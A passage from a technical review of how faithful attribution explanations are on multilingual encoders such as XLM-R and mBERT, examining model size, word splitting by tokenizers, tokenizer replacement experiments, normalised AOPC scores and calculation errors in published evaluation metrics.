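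Sufficiency is lower on the large model in all five languages. It averages 1.09 on XLM-R base and 1.01 on XLM-R large, where a random ranking scores 1. On the large model, 39 of the 75 combinations of task and method do worse than random. The gap grows most for integrated gradients (from −0.113 to −0.286) and the two attention methods, and hardly changes for input-times-gradient. (The paper's text names integrated gradients as the unchanged method, but its tables show input-times-gradient.)

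The comprehensiveness gap shrinks slightly from XLM-R base to XLM-R large, but only because of one unusual score. On English reading comprehension, integrated gradients scores 3.28 on XLM-R large, while the other four methods score between 0.61 and 0.83. If XLM-R base's score of 1.04 replaced the 3.28, the average gap would be −0.227, almost exactly the base model's. The comprehensiveness results are therefore no evidence that model size affects the gap in either direction.

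Since mBERT comes in only one size, the researchers also compared English BERT-base (109 million parameters) with BERT-large (340 million) on their three English tasks. Averaged over the five methods, sufficiency fell from 1.145 to 1.054 and comprehensiveness from 1.525 to 1.413. Attention's sufficiency fell the most, from 1.279 to 1.045, while integrated gradients improved slightly on both measures. The two models share a tokenizer, so word splitting can't explain these changes, but the comparison covers only one pair of models in one language.

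### Where the extra parameters are

XLM-R large and BERT-large have more layers and longer vectors than their base versions. XLM-R base is bigger than RoBERTa base only because it has a larger subword table. That table holds 192 million (250,000 × 768) of the model's 278 million parameters. Without their subword tables, most of the models that Zhao and Aletras list have nearly the same number of parameters.

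| Model | Vocabulary | All parameters | Subword table | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 30,000 | 109M | 23M | 86M |
| mBERT | 106,000 | 167M | 81M | 86M |
| English RoBERTa | 50,000 | 125M | 38M | 87M |
| French RoBERTa | 50,000 | 124M | 38M | 86M |
| XLM-R base | 250,000 | 278M | 192M | 86M |
| Hindi RoBERTa | 52,000 | 83M | 40M | 43M |

Zhao and Aletras suggest that larger models are more complex and therefore harder to explain. This could be true of XLM-R large, which has about 300 million parameters outside its subword table. But XLM-R base is no more complex than RoBERTa outside that table, and each prediction uses only a few of the table's rows. The mBERT results are also hard to attribute to size, because explanations were mostly more faithful on mBERT than on English BERT, even though mBERT is about one and a half times as large.

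Hindi RoBERTa has 43 million parameters outside its embeddings, about as many as six layers would hold. Every other single-language model in the study has 86 or 87 million, about enough for twelve layers. Hindi is therefore the only language in which XLM-R base is larger than its counterpart when embeddings are excluded, and the difference between the two models' results in Hindi is close to zero.

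### Fertility and splitting ratio

A larger vocabulary could still affect explanations by changing how words are split. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020) measures splitting by fertility (the average number of subwords per word) and by the splitting ratio (the share of words that the tokenizer breaks into two or more pieces).

Tokenizers with the same fertility can have different splitting ratios. If a tokenizer breaks one word in ten into five pieces and leaves the rest whole, its fertility is 1.4 and its splitting ratio is 10%. If it instead breaks four words in ten into two pieces each, its fertility is still 1.4 but its splitting ratio is 40%. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) criticises fertility because the average hides heavy fragmentation in this way.

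Zhao and Aletras measured both on their English, Spanish and French datasets.

| Language | Pair | Fertility, monolingual | Fertility, multilingual | Words split, monolingual | Words split, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 1.125 | 1.319 | 7.6% | 26.1% |
| Spanish | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 1.290 | 1.409 | 19.5% | 29.9% |
| French | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 1.345 | 1.531 | 21.1% | 32.5% |
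| English | BERT, mBERT | 1.115 | 1.179 | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | BERT, mBERT | 1.283 | 1.369 | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| French | BERT, mBERT | 1.456 | 1.461 | 13.4% | 13.9% |

XLM-R splits over three times as many English words as RoBERTa does, even though its vocabulary is five times as large, probably because it has to share that vocabulary among 100 languages. The difference between mBERT and BERT is much smaller. (The paper's summary table has the labels "RoBERTa" and "BERT" the wrong way round. Its text and its figures for individual datasets both confirm the order given here.)

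### How a split word can lower the score

In the ten-word sentence "El olor de la habitación del hotel era muy desagradable" ("The smell of the hotel room was very unpleasant"), Spanish BERT keeps "desagradable" whole, while mBERT splits it into "desa", "grada" and "ble". If both tokenizers keep the other nine words whole, the sentence has 10 tokens for Spanish BERT and 12 for mBERT, and a 10% rationale is one token for both.

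Suppose both models rely only on "desagradable", and an attribution method correctly ranks it, or its pieces, first. For Spanish BERT, the comprehensiveness test deletes the whole word, and the probability of "negative" falls from, say, 0.90 to 0.50. For mBERT, it deletes only "desa" and leaves the other two pieces, so the probability falls only to 0.80. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.40 for Spanish BERT and 0.10 for mBERT.

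Dividing by a random baseline doesn't remove the difference. For Spanish BERT, a random token is "desagradable" one time in ten, so the average drop from random deletion is 0.04 and the final score is 0.40/0.04 = 10. For mBERT, a random token is one of the three pieces a quarter of the time. If deleting any one piece causes a drop of 0.10, the random average is 0.025 and the final score is 0.10/0.025 = 4. The explanation is equally correct for both models, but mBERT's score is less than half as high.

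Word splitting could also raise comprehensiveness. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect language models, found that noise in the text reduced performance by 0.21 in other languages and 0.15 in English. It attributes this difference partly to tokenizers breaking corrupted words into unfamiliar fragments. Deleting "desa" also leaves fragments behind. If these disrupt the model's processing, its predicted probability may fall sharply, which would raise comprehensiveness.

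Comprehensiveness on Spanish reviews was higher on mBERT, the opposite of what the splitting account predicts for this pair of models. Some other factor outweighed any harm from splitting.

Deleting whole words could test this account, but it requires a single score for each word. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the SHAP scores of a word's pieces, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library of explanation methods, works with whole words by default because pieces can be hard to interpret. Taking the highest score still favours split words somewhat. If scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest score in a word split into three pieces would average 0.75, while the score of an unsplit word would average 0.5. Zhao and Aletras describe no step that joins pieces into words, and nobody seems to have repeated their comparison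 with whole-word deletion.

### The correlation with the faithfulness gap

Zhao and Aletras correlated the differences in word splitting with the faithfulness gaps. The difference in fertility has a correlation of −0.86 with the sufficiency gap and −0.91 with the comprehensiveness gap. The difference in splitting ratio has correlations of −0.86 and −0.79 with the same two gaps. The more a multilingual tokenizer splits words compared with its single-language counterpart, the less faithful the explanations are.

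These correlations are based on only six points, one for each of two model pairs in three languages. For XLM-R, the paper uses the large model's gaps, although it refers readers to its table for the base model. This makes little difference, because the two versions share a tokenizer and the base model's gaps give similar correlations with fertility (−0.83 and −0.94).

A bigger problem is that the six points form two clusters. The three mBERT pairs have small fertility differences and positive gaps, and the three XLM-R pairs have larger fertility differences and negative gaps. Any variable that separates XLM-R from mBERT would therefore correlate strongly with the gap. A variable that is 1 for XLM-R and 0 for mBERT correlates at −0.99 with the same sufficiency gaps, more strongly than fertility does, and at −0.89 with the comprehensiveness gaps.

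Looking at XLM-R alone is more informative. Across its nine English, Spanish and French tasks, the fertility difference correlates at only −0.09 with the base model's comprehensiveness gap. French review sentiment has by far the largest gap (−1.04) but the second-smallest fertility difference (0.138). French paraphrase has a larger fertility difference (0.217) but a gap of only −0.07. Leaving out French review sentiment strengthens the correlation to −0.41, which is still weak for eight points.

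The difference also has the wrong sign for word splitting to be its main cause. mBERT splits words slightly more than BERT does, so its explanations should then be slightly less faithful. Zhao and Aletras respond that the gap turns negative only when the fertility difference exceeds 0.1. That fits the six data points, but they chose the threshold after seeing the data.

The correlation also leaves out Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, and Hindi, where the researchers saw no substantial gap. The Hindi results are hard to explain by word splitting. Hindi RoBERTa has a fertility of 3.67 and splits 87% of words, while XLM-R has a fertility of 1.52 and splits 33%. If splitting made explanations less faithful, they should be much more faithful on XLM-R, but they are about equally faithful on both models. Hindi mBERT's fertility is 0.36 higher than Hindi BERT's, well over the threshold,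 yet mBERT's sufficiency is slightly better. With Hindi included, the correlations between fertility and the two gaps drop to −0.10 and −0.14, though Hindi RoBERTa is so extreme that it dominates both figures.

In Hindi, XLM-R's advantage of splitting words less may cancel out its disadvantage of being a larger network. The lack of a Hindi sentiment task may also keep the gap small.

Recent studies of other outcomes show that fertility can easily be a proxy for other factors. *LAMB* (2026) compared 12 tokenizers on Latin and found that lower fertility went with better part-of-speech tagging (a correlation of −0.94) and name recognition (−0.80). It warns that low fertility may partly reflect overlap between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that fertility correlated at −0.755 and −0.875 with two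 measures of how language models represent their role as assistant in different languages. Only the second association remained after controlling for how much web text each language has.

### Replacing XLM-R's tokenizer

A better test is to change the tokenizer and see whether faithfulness changes. Zhao and Aletras ran this test in French, where the gap was largest, using four models: French RoBERTa, ordinary XLM-R, an English RoBERTa adapted to French, and an XLM-R adapted to French.

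A new tokenizer needs a new subword table, because the old table has no rows for the new subwords. For English RoBERTa, they used a method that Minixhofer, Paischer and Rekabsaz (2021), in *WECHSEL*, developed for moving a model from one language to another. It has five steps:

1. Copy everything except the subword table from the English model.
2. Take ready-made word vectors for English and French and align them with a bilingual dictionary, so that translations have similar vectors.
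3. Build a vector for every English and French subword by adding up the vectors of the letter sequences in it.
4. For each French subword, find the ten English subwords with the most similar vectors and average their rows from the English model's table.
5. Train the whole model further on French text.

The average in step 4 gives more weight to closer neighbours. If $s_{xy}$ is the similarity between French subword $x$ and English subword $y$, and $J_x$ is the set of ten neighbours, the new row is

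$$e_x = \frac{\sum_{y \in J_x} \exp(s_{xy}/0.1)\, e_y}{\sum_{y \in J_x} \exp(s_{xy}/0.1)}$$

With this formula, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.7.

For XLM-R, they used *FOCUS* (Dobler and de Melo, 2023), a method for specialising a multilingual model in one language. XLM-R's embedding table already has rows for many French subwords, and FOCUS copies these unchanged. It then trains simple word vectors on French text split by the new tokenizer, and uses them to compare each missing subword with all the shared ones. The missing subword's row is a weighted average of the shared subwords' rows. A function called sparsemax computes the weights from the similarities and sets most of them to zero. For example, with only three shared subwords and similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights would be 0.7, 0.3 and 0. FOCUS needs no dictionary, because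 XLM-R's table already covers French.

Zhao and Aletras then measured faithfulness on the three French tasks. The table averages their scores over the five attribution methods.

| Model | Tokenizer | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.241 | 1.510 |
| English RoBERTa adapted to French | French | 1.220 | 1.345 |
| XLM-R adapted to French | French | 1.190 | 1.370 |
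| XLM-R | Multilingual | 1.049 | 1.055 |

Adapting XLM-R to French closes 73% of the sufficiency gap and 69% of the comprehensiveness gap. Most methods improve on both measures, although DeepLIFT's sufficiency barely changes (from 1.013 to 1.032). Zhao and Aletras conclude that the gap comes mainly from tokenization and less from how the models process meaning.

### What else changed with the tokenizer

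The XLM-R result is the paper's strongest evidence that the tokenizer matters. The adapted English RoBERTa provides weaker evidence. It was never multilingual, so its good scores could equally be because training on 100 languages makes explanations less faithful.

Even for XLM-R, the tokenizer swap changes more than where words are split. Thousands of French subwords get new embedding rows, each an average of other rows. These averaged rows may resemble one another more than the originals did, which could affect gradient methods, since they multiply by the row or integrate along a path to it. Swapping in a French tokenizer that splits words as often as XLM-R's would show whether the amount of splitting causes the difference, but the experiment doesn't include this control.

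The vocabulary size also changes. Dobler and de Melo calculate that replacing XLM-R's 250,000 subwords with 50,000 reduces the model from 278 to 124 million parameters. Zhao and Aletras write in their main text that FOCUS replaced the tokenizer, but in their appendix that it extended the existing embedding table, so it is unclear whether they made this reduction. The difference may not matter much, since a prediction never uses most of the table.

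Further training in French could matter more. Minixhofer and colleagues trained their French model for another 250,000 steps on 65.5 billion tokens, which raised its XNLI accuracy from 78.3% to 82.4%. Dobler and de Melo normally train for 12.8 billion tokens after the swap. Zhao and Aletras don't mention further training for their adapted XLM-R. Any such training could explain part of the improvement. Without it, the model could adjust to its new table only during fine-tuning.

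Dobler and de Melo trained the control that would settle this, an XLM-R that keeps its original tokenizer but gets the same extra training. The extra training barely changed accuracy on German XNLI (78.8% to 78.9%) but raised it in Swahili (69.1% to 72.4%). In German, this model was also more accurate than the one with a replaced vocabulary. Nobody seems to have measured the faithfulness of explanations on such a model.

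The French tokenizers also differ slightly. Zhao and Aletras say all three French-tokenizer models share one, but they used a published WECHSEL model, for which Minixhofer and colleagues had trained their own tokenizer. The file of merge rules, which determines how the tokenizer builds subwords, is 514 kB in that model (benjamin's *roberta-base-wechsel-french*) and 506 kB in the French RoBERTa (ClassCat's *roberta-base-french*). ClassCat also labels its model "uncased" in *RoBERTa French base model (Uncased)*, meaning that it ignores capital letters, which XLM-R distinguishes. Giving XLM-R this tokenizer may therefore have removed capitals as well as reduced splits.

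### Designs that would isolate word splitting

To study accuracy, Rust and colleagues trained new single-language models on the same data, some with a tokenizer made for that language and some with mBERT's. They found that a dedicated tokenizer was as important for accuracy as the amount of training data. Running attribution methods on pairs of these models would show the effect of the tokenizer without the differences in training text that complicate the French experiment. Finnish, Turkish, Korean, Arabic and Russian would be good languages to start with, because mBERT's tokenizer splits words in all five far more than single-language tokenizers do.

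Comparing words within one model takes less compute. Subwords just above and just below a tokenizer's vocabulary cutoff are very similar, but the tokenizer keeps only those above it whole. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) used this comparison to show that models give a string significantly more probability when it is a single subword than when the tokenizer splits it. Most of its experiments used small English models and none concerned explanations, but the same comparison could show whether splitting lowers a word's attribution score.

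The few recent studies that connect tokenizers with attribution don't settle the question. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that splitting text too finely may limit how well methods that hide parts of the input can recover the important tokens. The hotel sentence has 1,024 possible subsets as ten whole words and 4,096 as twelve tokens, so a fixed number of queries covers a smaller share of the subsets after splitting. The paper leaves testing this experimentally to future work. *ICE* reports that in generative models the number of tokens per word does not predict faithfulness.

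Where a word is split may matter as much as how many pieces it is split into. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) shows attribution scores for a Turkish model whose subwords follow meaningful parts of words. The highest scores fall on negation markers and other endings that change the meaning. In such cases, a single piece can explain a prediction better than the whole word. These are individual examples without a test of faithfulness, but they suggest that splitting "desagradable" after "des", the part that makes it negative, could be less harmful than mBERT's split after "desa", even though fertility is the same.

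## Whether faithfulness scores of two models can be compared

The evidence that explanations are less faithful on XLM-R comes from comparing scores between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such comparisons can mislead, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the model as well as the explanation. A lower score on XLM-R may mean that the explanation is worse, or only that the evidence for XLM-R's predictions is spread over more tokens. Rankings of attribution methods within one model are much less likely to mislead.

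### How a perfect explanation can score worse

Edin and colleagues remove the input features (here, words) one at a time until none are left, and average the drop in the model's output over all $N$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:i})\big]$$

Here $r_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ features removed, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Comprehensiveness removes the most important features first, so a high score is good, while sufficiency removes the least important first, so a low score is good.

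Their first example has two models with four inputs, each 0 or 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4 \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

With all inputs at 1, both models output 1, and each input contributes exactly its coefficient. A perfect explanation of $f_1$ removes $x_4$, $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_3$ in that order. These removals lower the output by a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.90. Sufficiency is also worse on $f_1$ (0.50 against 0.35). Both explanations are perfect, and $f_1$ scores worse only because it relies on more of its inputs.

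A flawed explanation of one model can even score higher than a perfect explanation of another. If a method wrongly ranks $x_4$ above $x_3$ on $f_2$, its comprehensiveness is 0.775, while the perfect explanation on $f_1$ scores 0.75. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be a good property in a model, but they would measure it separately, using entropy.

Their second example adds interactions between inputs:

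$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4) \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$$

The model $f_3$ resembles a review with two words of praise, either of which is enough for a positive label. The model $f_4$ resembles a phrase that means nothing unless both words are present. Removing $x_1$ alone leaves the output of $f_3$ unchanged but lowers that of $f_4$ by 0.7. Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal and found that the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.60 on $f_3$ and 0.925 on $f_4$, while the best possible sufficiency is 0.325 on $f_3$ and 0.65 on $f_4$. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so $f_4$ looks better on the first measure and $f_3$ on the second.

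### The normalised score

Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can reach for a given model and input, and rescale between them:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{high}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}$$

(The paper's formula mistakenly puts the upper limit in the numerator, but its algorithm uses the lower one.) The perfect explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both have a comprehensiveness of 1, and the score of the flawed explanation of $f_2$ drops to $(0.775 - 0.35)/(0.90 - 0.35) = 0.77$.

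The exact version of the method tries all $N!$ orders. Twelve words have 479 million orders. The model's output depends only on which words are missing, so storing the outputs would reduce this to 4,096 runs of the model, but 20 words would still need over a million. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a beam search, adapted from Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*:

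1. Start with an empty order of removal.
2. Extend it with each remaining word in turn, and run the model on the text without the words removed so far.
3. Add the drop in output to a running total for each order.
4. Keep the $B$ orders with the highest totals and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every word is gone, then divide the highest total by $N$ to get the upper limit.
6. Search again, keeping the lowest totals, to get the lower limit.

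The beam size $B$ is doubled until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for most of the datasets, but AG News needed 1,000, possibly because some of its words matter only in combination.

The search takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model, compared with $N$ for the ordinary score. With a beam of 5 on an A100 graphics processor, the search with BERT took about a minute for a 100-word text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. A typical 37-word AG News article needs about as many runs with a beam of 1,000 as the 512-token text does with a beam of 5. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method they test on the same model and texts.

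### How normalisation changed the rankings

Edin and colleagues tested 12 publicly available models based on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), RoBERTa and GPT-2. Each had been fine-tuned on one of five English datasets: three for sentiment (Yelp, IMDB and SST-2), one for news topics (AG News) and one for natural language inference (SNLI).

On 339 short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on the faithfulness score, found by exact search, was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa fine-tuned on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT fine-tuned on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for that RoBERTa but poor for that BERT.

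The researchers then compared rankings before and after normalisation on longer texts, using eight attribution methods. The table gives Kendall correlations, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Dataset | Ranking models, comprehensiveness | Ranking models, sufficiency | Ranking methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
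| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the order of models more than the order of methods. Edin and colleagues say this pattern is consistent across all datasets, but on SNLI the order of models by sufficiency didn't change, and on SST-2 the two comprehensiveness figures are almost equal. The model correlations for SNLI and AG News are imprecise because only three models were fine-tuned on each.

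Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT fine-tuned on IMDB, but 0.44 for a RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as that features act independently, hold less well for this RoBERTa. Normalising the five-language results might therefore leave a gap between XLM-R and RoBERTa too.

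Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, advised against comparing models by their faithfulness scores. They masked tokens in order of importance until the predicted class changed, and gave higher scores to models whose predictions changed sooner. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate (macro F1 of 90.3 and 90.7) but scored 30.4 and 11.8. RoBERTa's prediction never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment should rarely make it toxic. RoBERTa's low score may therefore reflect sensible behaviour instead of poor explanations.

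### Why rankings within one model mostly survive

For a single text and model, normalisation cannot change the order of two methods, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same positive number. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses this property to define when two versions of a measure are equivalent. The subtracted number and the divisor may depend on the model and the input, but not on the explanation.

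Normalisation can still change the order of methods when researchers average over many texts. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.05 on a text where the limits are 0.1 apart, and B beats A by 0.10 on a text where they are 0.5 apart. B has the higher average before normalisation. After normalisation, A leads by 0.5 on the first text and B leads by 0.2 on the second, so A has the higher average. This would explain why the correlations for methods in the table are high but below 1.

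*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) also gives independent support for using these measures within a model. It tested six faithfulness measures on how well they distinguish relatively faithful explanations from random ones, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best.

However, Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In an extreme case, the model $f_3$, the ranking $x_2, x_4, x_3, x_1$ has the best possible sufficiency because its top two features are enough to keep the output at 1. It also has the worst possible comprehensiveness because removing those two features changes nothing while $x_1$ and $x_3$ remain. Normalisation gives this ranking a perfect score for sufficiency and zero for comprehensiveness, but it can't be used to decide which measure to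 trust.

### Why a random baseline or an empty input is not enough

Zhao and Aletras correct their scores in two ways, but neither adjusts for the best score a model allows. They first divide by the drop from the full text to an empty input. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) designed this correction in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* to remove the effects of class bias and poorly calibrated probabilities. For instance, one of their models labelled even an empty comment as "no attack", so an empty rationale seemed perfectly sufficient for that label. All four toy models go from 1 to 0 when the input is emptied, so dividing by this drop leaves their scores unchanged.

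Carton and colleagues warn against comparing models "without care". They found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness could keep fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled. Zhao and Aletras explain only one training run per model and task, so some of the gaps they report could come from such fluctuations.

Their other correction divides a score by the score of a random ranking. The next table applies this correction to the best comprehensiveness score possible for each toy model.

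| Model | Lowest | Random, on average | Highest | Highest divided by random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 1.20 |
| $f_2$ | 0.350 | 0.625 | 0.900 | 1.44 |
| $f_3$ | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.600 | 1.44 |
| $f_4$ | 0.650 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 1.11 |

Even the best possible explanation of $f_4$ scores only 1.11, because removing almost any input already damages the prediction.

Short rationales make the problem worse. For example, suppose two models each compute their output for a 20-token review as a sum over tokens. One relies equally on two tokens and the other equally on ten, and both have perfect explanations. A 10% rationale contains two tokens. Removing them eliminates all of the first model's output and a fifth of the second's, while removing two random tokens eliminates a tenth of each model's output on average. The final scores are therefore 10 and 2. With a 20% rationale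 they are 5 and 2, and with a 50% rationale both are 2. Rescaled sufficiency gives the same scores at each length.

In this example, the models' scores differ even though neither explanation is better than the other. The gap shrinks as the rationale gets longer and disappears at 50%. The sufficiency gap between mBERT and BERT also shrank as the rationale grew from 10% to 50%, so part of that gap may reflect how widely each model spreads its evidence.

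Huang and Chan's correction for soft sufficiency makes different attribution methods keep the same share of the text, but the best attainable score can still differ between models.

### Weaknesses of the normalised score

Normalisation fixes the scores of the best and worst rankings across models, but the average score of a random ranking still varies. In the toy examples, a random ranking averages a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.50 on $f_1$ and $f_2$, 0.33 on $f_3$ and 0.67 on $f_4$. A score of 0.6 is therefore better than chance on $f_3$ but worse than chance on $f_4$. Reporting the average random score alongside each normalised score would show this.

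Normalisation also assumes that the ranking with the best score is the most faithful one. Zhou and Shah ask why, if so, researchers don't use the ranking found by the search as the explanation. They tried this on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film reviews. The searched ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.740, against 0.682 for LIME, 0.525 for integrated gradients and 0.218 for random scores. The search could be exploiting the model's odd reactions to altered sentences, but Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence of this, and their rankings also did well on tests with known answers.

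The limits also depend on how the test removes words. Edin and colleagues replace them with a mask token if the model has one, while other studies delete them. *ICE* reports that this choice affects results across languages in generative models, for both gradients and attention.

### What this means for the results on XLM-R

Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compare unnormalised scores across models and may need re-evaluation. Zhao and Aletras's study is not on the list, but the same objection applies to its comparisons of multilingual with single-language models and of XLM-R base with XLM-R large. Excluding AG News, XLM-R's comprehensiveness averages only 1.04 times that of random rankings. If XLM-R's predictions depend on evidence spread across many tokens, or if removing almost any token disrupts them, a ratio of 1.04 could be close to the best attainable.

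The French tokenizer experiment has the same weakness, because splitting fewer words can raise the score of an equally good explanation. In the earlier hotel example, the correct ranking scored 10 with one tokenizer and 4 with the other. Its normalised comprehensiveness would be 1 with both, because the search for the upper limit uses the same pieces as the explanation.

Comparisons of faithfulness scores between languages may not be reliable even within one model, because the limits on the scores vary from text to text. The best possible score on XLM-R may differ between French reviews and Hindi headlines, regardless of how well a method works in either language.

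The order of the methods on XLM-R is more reliable than the difference in scores between the two kinds of model, which is hard to interpret. Integrated gradients and the two attention methods have the highest average comprehensiveness on both XLM-R and the single-language RoBERTa models, so the choice of method seems to carry over.

Nobody seems to have applied the normalised score to XLM-R or mBERT yet, although computing time is not a major obstacle for short texts. The Spanish XNLI test set has 2,490 sentence pairs averaging 28 words, so a word-level search with a beam of 5 would need about 10 million runs. These would take a little over three hours per model at the speed Edin and colleagues report for BERT.

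## Explanation quality and model size on English text

Two studies of English classifiers suggest that explanations don't reliably improve with encoder size. In *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025), agreement with people rose with model size for three attribution methods and fell for two. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) tested LIME on one model family. LIME's agreement with people hardly changed with size, while its comprehensiveness tended to rise. Mersha and colleagues included XLM-R large but tested it only in English, so their study can't show how explanations vary between languages.

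### Five encoders and four measures

Mersha and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders to classify the sentiment of IMDB film reviews and of tweets. From smallest to largest, the models are TinyBERT (a compressed BERT with 14.5 million parameters), BERT-base, BERT-large, XLM-R large and DeBERTa-xlarge, from a later family of BERT-like encoders. They explained the models' predictions with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and attention weights. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025), contains the same scores for four of these methods, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

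Their measure of agreement with people compares two rankings of the important words, one from the attribution method and one from annotators. With $n$ ranked words, it is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(k)\,\text{rel}(k)$$

where $\text{rel}(k)$ is 1 if both rankings have the same word at position $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $P(k)$ is the share of the first $k$ positions that match. The earlier paper gives an example in which annotators rank "fantastic", "fascinating", "absolutely", "delightful" and "movie", and the method swaps the last two. The score is $(1+1+1)/5 = 0.6$. Swapping the first two instead would give 0.29. A method that finds all five words but puts each in the wrong position scores zero.

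Robustness is the average change in a word's score after a small edit to the text, such as replacing a word with a synonym, so lower is better. Because the formula doesn't correct for scale, multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would make its robustness ten times worse without changing its explanations. This makes it hard to compare methods that express importance in different units.

To measure consistency, the researchers train two copies of a model from different random seeds. For each text, they measure how much the copies' attention weights differ and how much their explanations differ. Consistency is the rank correlation between these two differences across all texts. When attention is the explanation method, the score is 0.9999 on every model and both datasets, almost by definition, because both differences come from attention weights. For the other methods, a high score means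 that explanations differ more where attention differs more, which is useful only if attention is itself a good guide to the model's reasoning.

The earlier paper also tested Grad-CAM, a gradient method from image recognition, and found consistencies between −0.83 and −0.97. It interprets these as severe inconsistency, but an inconsistent method should score near zero. A correlation close to −1 more likely comes from a reversed sign, for example from comparing a distance with a similarity.

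Contrastivity measures how much the explanations for two classes differ:

$$\text{contrastivity} = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are word $i$'s shares of the total importance for each class. If "wonderful" and "plot" have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 for the positive class and 0.2 and 0.8 for the negative class, contrastivity is 0.83. If the shares are the same for both classes, it is zero. Attention weights don't depend on which class is being explained, so attention should score poorly, and it has the lowest score on every model.

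None of the four measures tests faithfulness by removing words and checking the prediction.

### Scores on XLM-R large

The combined score is the average of agreement, consistency, contrastivity and one minus robustness. The table shows XLM-R's results on film reviews, with the combined score as reported and as recomputed from the four measures.

| Method | Agreement | Robustness (lower is better) | Consistency | Contrastivity | Combined, reported | Combined, recomputed |
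|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.9445 | 0.0078 | 0.9837 | 0.6288 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| SHAP | 0.5634 | 0.1547 | 0.9569 | 0.5565 | 0.750 | 0.731 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.2985 | 0.3288 | 0.9498 | 0.4366 | 0.757 | 0.589 |
| LRP | 0.2011 | 0.8549 | 0.9801 | 0.8456 | 0.674 | 0.543 |
| Attention | 0.0859 | 0.0058 | 0.9999 | 0.0761 | 0.556 | 0.539 |

Only LIME's combined score is correct. For XLM-R on film reviews, integrated gradients should score 0.589 instead of 0.757, which puts it behind SHAP. The error also reverses the trend with model size. The reported score for integrated gradients rises from 0.698 on TinyBERT to 0.757 on XLM-R, but the recomputed score falls from 0.622 to 0.589.

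Some of the errors look like copying mistakes. SHAP's combined scores for the four smaller models are identical on film reviews and tweets, even though the measures they combine differ. LIME's combined score on DeBERTa is 0.8611 for both datasets, which is correct for tweets but should be 0.881 for film reviews. The four separate measures are therefore more reliable than the combined score.

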